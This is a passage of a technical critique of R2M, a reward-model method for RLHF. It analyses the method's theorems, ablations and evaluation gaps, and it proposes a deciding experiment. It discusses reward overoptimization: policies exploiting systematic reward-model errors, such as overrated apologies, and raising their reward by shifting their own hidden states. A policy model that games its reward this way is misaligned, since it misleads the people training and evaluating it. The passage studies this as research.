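Δ measures policy shift, from 0 if the current policy gives every response the same probability as the starting policy does, to 1 if the two have no responses in common. C limits how much a wrong hidden vector can change the score, and L sets how much the shift can add to the error. γ is the average cosine similarity between an ideal vector and the one R2M obtains using the policy's hidden states. If γ is above zero, the upper limit on error is lower for R2M.

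A smaller upper bound on the error does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose an ordinary reward model has an error of 0.2 and an upper bound of 1.5, while R2M has an error of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1.2. Both errors are within their bounds, but R2M's error is larger.

The proof also treats the two models unequally. It assumes the worst case for the ordinary reward model, whose scores may be off by the full amount C because it doesn't receive the policy's hidden states. But the ordinary model also has a final vector, with some similarity γ₀ to the ideal one, so the steps used for R2M would limit its error to C √(1 − γ₀) + LΔ. R2M's limit is lower than this only if γ exceeds γ₀, that is, only if the policy's hidden states improve the vector. The theorem doesn't address whether they do, which is the point in dispute. At the start of training, R2M puts all its weight on the text and the two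 models give identical scores, but the theorem still assigns them different limits.

The term for policy shift, LΔ, is the same in both inequalities. Huang and colleagues nevertheless derive a corollary that R2M's relative advantage grows with the shift. The formulas give the opposite result, since the relative reduction is

C (1 − √(1 − γ)) / (C + LΔ)

and a larger Δ makes the denominator larger. The table uses C = L = 1 and γ = 0.5.

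| Policy shift Δ | Limit for an ordinary reward model | Limit for R2M | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 15% |

The relative reduction would stay at 29 per cent only if γ rose from 0.5 to 0.83 as the shift grew from 0 to 1, and the theorem does not imply that γ rises.

The proof also ignores differences in vector length. It assumes that no vector is longer than some length D, then bounds the distance between two vectors by D √(2(1 − cosine)). A vector of length D/2 that points in the same direction as one of length D has a cosine of 1 with it, so the formula puts them at distance zero even though they are D/2 apart. Because the head is linear, the shorter vector would get half the score of the longer one. Under the stated assumptions, the first term of R2M's limit can't fall below about 0.71C, however well the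 directions match. The theorem doesn't support R2M's measured results, though they don't depend on it.

### The entropy loss and the size of reward gaps

R2M's second loss is meant to help when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses in a group. Huang and colleagues measure how close the scores are by the entropy of the standardized scores, and they take the maximum, log K for K responses, to mean that the scores are nearly equal. But standardizing removes the size of the gaps, so nearly equal scores can still have low entropy. Reaching the maximum for eight responses, about 2.08, would require eight exactly equal scores, and the standardized scores would then be undefined because standardizing would divide zero by zero.

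Their second theorem proves that including this entropy in the loss lowers the entropy. The main step of the proof works for almost any quantity added to a loss, and it doesn't show that the gaps between scores widen. They also argue that the term won't reinforce random noise, because noise in the scores of equally good responses cancels out on average. This assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. But policies exploit systematic errors, which don't cancel out, such as when a reward model consistently overrates apologies.

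Wider gaps between scores would be useful in themselves. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's responses to one prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. Tripling every gap multiplies the variance by nine and roughly halves this lower bound. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one policy quickly may give nearly equal scores to another policy's responses. This is a good argument for adapting the reward model during training, though it concerns speed more than accuracy.

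R2M's Bradley-Terry loss can widen the gaps between scores, because it keeps falling as the highest score in a group moves away from the lowest. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy π* as halving the KL weight, so R2M's gains may come partly from loosening the KL penalty in effect. Its policies did move further from the reference policy. But the results with GRPO count against this as the main explanation. In its usual form, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which cancels out the size of the gaps, yet R2M raised LLaMA's length-controlled win rate by 6.1 points with GRPO, as much as with RLOO.

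### Missing comparisons

Huang and colleagues compared R2M with four reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO, GRPO, ReMax and REINFORCE++. These differ in how they update the policy and offer no particular protection against the reward model's errors. With LLaMA, the four algorithms' length-controlled win rates were between 28.4 and 29.5 per cent. The experiments did not include ensembles, weight averaging or AdvPO, all of which the paper criticizes. They also did not include OCRM. The version with offline retraining used existing preference labels before reinforcement learning began, so it didn't test retraining that follows the policy.

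The paper doesn't report the KL weight or vary it. A larger weight would have improved plain RLOO if training had gone past the peak in quality that Gao and colleagues describe, and a smaller weight would have improved it if training had stopped before that peak. A single run at one weight can't show how much of R2M's advantage a better weight would have removed.

Huang and colleagues also judge quality only at the end of training. During training they plot the reward model's score and the KL divergence, which can't reveal overoptimization. R2M's higher average rewards aren't a sign of reliable scoring, as they suggest, because the average score has no absolute meaning. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to conversational questions out of ten, R2M's gains over RLOO were small, from 7.1 to 7.3 for LLaMA and from 6.4 to 6.7 for Qwen.

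The accuracy test has a different weakness. It used fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, while reinforcement learning applies a reward model only to what the policy writes. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other responses can mislead when those responses differ substantially from the policy's own. For example, in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, eight strong reward models ranged from 55.5 to 68.5 per cent in benchmark accuracy, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate of the eight produced the best policy. *RewardBench 2* concludes that the relation between reward model and policy matters in addition to accuracy, which supports the general idea behind R2M but not the use of this accuracy test.

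### What the ablations rule out

The best evidence against these doubts comes from experiments in which Huang and colleagues removed parts of R2M. In their ICML summary, they attribute the gains to R2M's learned use of the policy's hidden states, citing the weaker results of the untrained and head-only versions.

The comparison with head-only updates is more informative. With LLaMA and RLOO, R2M's length-controlled win rate was 3.5 points higher. Chance could explain that difference, because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and the standard error would be about 2.3 points if the two rates were independent. But R2M was ahead in all six combinations of task, policy and algorithm, including by 14.7 points on summaries with RLOO, and chance can't plausibly explain the whole pattern.

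The cause of the difference is less clear. The head-only version lacked both the policy's hidden states and the cross-attention module. It also reused the scores from before the policy update, while R2M computed new ones.

R2M lost its advantage when noise replaced the hidden states, even though the module remained. This shows that the hidden states carry useful information, but not that the information concerns policy shift. The hidden states for a response depend on both its text and the policy's current weights, and noise destroys both kinds of information. R2M may do better simply because a second language model processes the response. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and the reward model encode text differently, so each may represent features that the other misses. A frozen copy of the starting policy could provide this benefit just as well, but the paper does not test one.

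Other work gives reasons to take that possibility seriously. Fel and colleagues found that a reward based on a frozen copy of the initial policy led to less harmful behaviour than several continuously updated probes did, at the same level of usefulness. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write problems of suitable difficulty, with a reward called PROPEL that also uses hidden states. They took these from a frozen copy so that the policy could not raise its reward by shifting its own hidden states, which is a risk whenever a reward depends on the current policy's internals.

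Using the current policy's states also makes the reward model's task harder. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted to a model before reinforcement learning fell from 0.864 to 0.714 by the end of training. A probe refitted at each checkpoint ended at 0.792. This supports updating the part of R2M that reads the hidden states, but refitting recovered only about half of the drop in this study. The probes were also fitted to known answers, which R2M doesn't have.

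### Labels that repeat the reward model's mistakes

R2M trains on pairs made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. Huang and colleagues choose these extremes to make the labels reliable, and this works under favourable conditions. If quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the reward model ranks a random pair correctly 75 per cent of the time, but the highest and lowest of eight responses about 96 per cent of the time. Training on such clear cases could plausibly help the cross-attention learn to distinguish quality in closer pairs, which may be why R2M became more accurate without new human labels.

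The favourable conditions fail when the error follows a pattern. Suppose the reward model that overrated apologies in the example from Huang and colleagues scores eight responses. Two contain a needless apology, which makes them worse, yet they score 2 points above the other six. R2M marks an apologetic response as preferred and one of the others as rejected, so training widens the gap, as it does for long responses in the length example. Hidden states may separate the two kinds of response very clearly, but the labels are still wrong. Once all eight responses contain apologies, the pair no longer contrasts an apology with its absence, so later updates can't teach the reward model that apologies are bad. The R2M paper doesn't test this case.

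Related methods show how such a loop can develop. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a language model that learned from its own most consistent answers. At first it performed about as well as when trained with correct answers, but training then favoured consistency over correctness, which risked eventual collapse. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) traces similar failures to rewards that depend on the policy's confidence. These rewards overrate confident mistakes and so make the policy more confident in them. Combining rewards from several different models weakened the loop and brought results within 3.6 per cent of those from training with verified answers.

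R2M is less exposed than these methods because its scores come from a separate reward model already trained on preference data. But feeding the policy's hidden states into that model makes the two less separate. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. R2M's published runs are also short. The sample counts correspond to 100 steps on dialogue and about 122 on summaries, which may be too few for a slow drift to appear.

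### Missing features and missing labels

R2M freezes the reward model's encoder and updates the parts above it. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, help to show what such an update can achieve. They analyse a reward model that receives only the prompt and response, under the policy shift that its own scores cause. To make the mathematics tractable, they replace the text with a long list x of independent, normally distributed numbers and let the true reward depend on a single direction θ in it:

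true reward = f(θ · x)

A network with N units first learns the direction, much as an encoder learns features, and then fits its output layer, which corresponds to the head. Both stages give more weight to high-reward examples, because the trained policy will produce more of them. This policy is the optimum π* under a KL penalty with weight β.

Higuchi and colleagues then derive an upper limit on how much true reward the policy loses because the reward model is imperfect. One part of the limit is proportional to 1/N + ε, where ε measures how far the learned features miss the true direction. Training the output layer on more labelled examples reduces another part of the limit but not this one. So if an encoder has missed something people care about, retraining the output layer can't be expected to make up for it. This is probably the best theoretical case for R2M's cross-attention, which brings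 in features from a second network. But any network that represents the missing feature would do, so the result is not a reason to use the current policy in particular.

The analysis also shows why it is risky to use an imperfect reward to guide its own correction. In the best case, training weights each example by its observed reward. If f has an ordinary rounded peak, halving β then multiplies the part that comes from missed features by about 3.4, leaving aside a factor for how well the data cover the policy's responses. If a frozen proxy reward sets the weights instead, the multiplier can be much larger, up to 64 when the features span ten dimensions. In this set-up the proxy decides only how much each example counts and the labels stay correct, whereas R2M also gets its labels from the proxy.

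Like those in the R2M theorem, these results are upper limits, so they show which errors can grow but not how large they are in a real language model. They do suggest that a text-only reward model can cope with policy shift if it has the right features and enough correctly labelled examples of high-reward text. When it fails, it may lack either features or labels, and hidden states can supply only features.

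### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would compare versions of R2M that differ only in the source of the hidden states. The first would use the current policy's hidden states, as R2M does now. The second would use those of the frozen reference policy, which adds almost no computation because the KL penalty already requires running every response through that policy. The third would give the same cross-attention module the reward model's own hidden states for each token, so it would have as many trainable parameters but no second language model. All three would start from the same reward model and train on pairs chosen in the same way.

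Ensembles, AdvPO and OCRM should run alongside them with similar amounts of computation. Each method would need several random seeds, and also several KL weights because R2M can change the scale of the reward. The runs should continue until quality clearly falls for at least some methods, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a method prevents overoptimization or merely delays it.

People, or an evaluator with no part in the training, would compare new responses from each policy at regular intervals. PROPEL also kept its evaluation separate from training. It measured the difficulty of new problems from the trained policy by having another model try to solve them, and never used the probe's score as evidence of success. Detecting a 3-point difference between win rates near 50 per cent, with a margin of two standard errors, would require about 2,200 judgements per policy. The same judgements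 would show how accurate each reward model is on the responses it has to score.

Part of the experiment should test a reward model with a known mistake. Researchers could train the initial reward model on labels that favour apologies, but judge the policies by a standard that doesn't. They could then use R2M to score a fixed set of responses at many training steps and check whether its scores for the apologetic ones move towards the true values or away from them. If the scores move away, R2M is reinforcing the mistake, whatever its overall win rate.

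If the version with the current policy's hidden states produced better policies than the version with frozen ones, Huang and colleagues would be right that a reward model gains from following the policy's internal changes. If the two did equally well and both beat the version without a second language model, R2M's advantage would come from reading the text better. Its published win rates would still hold, but they would no longer be evidence that earlier methods failed because they lacked access to the policy's hidden states.
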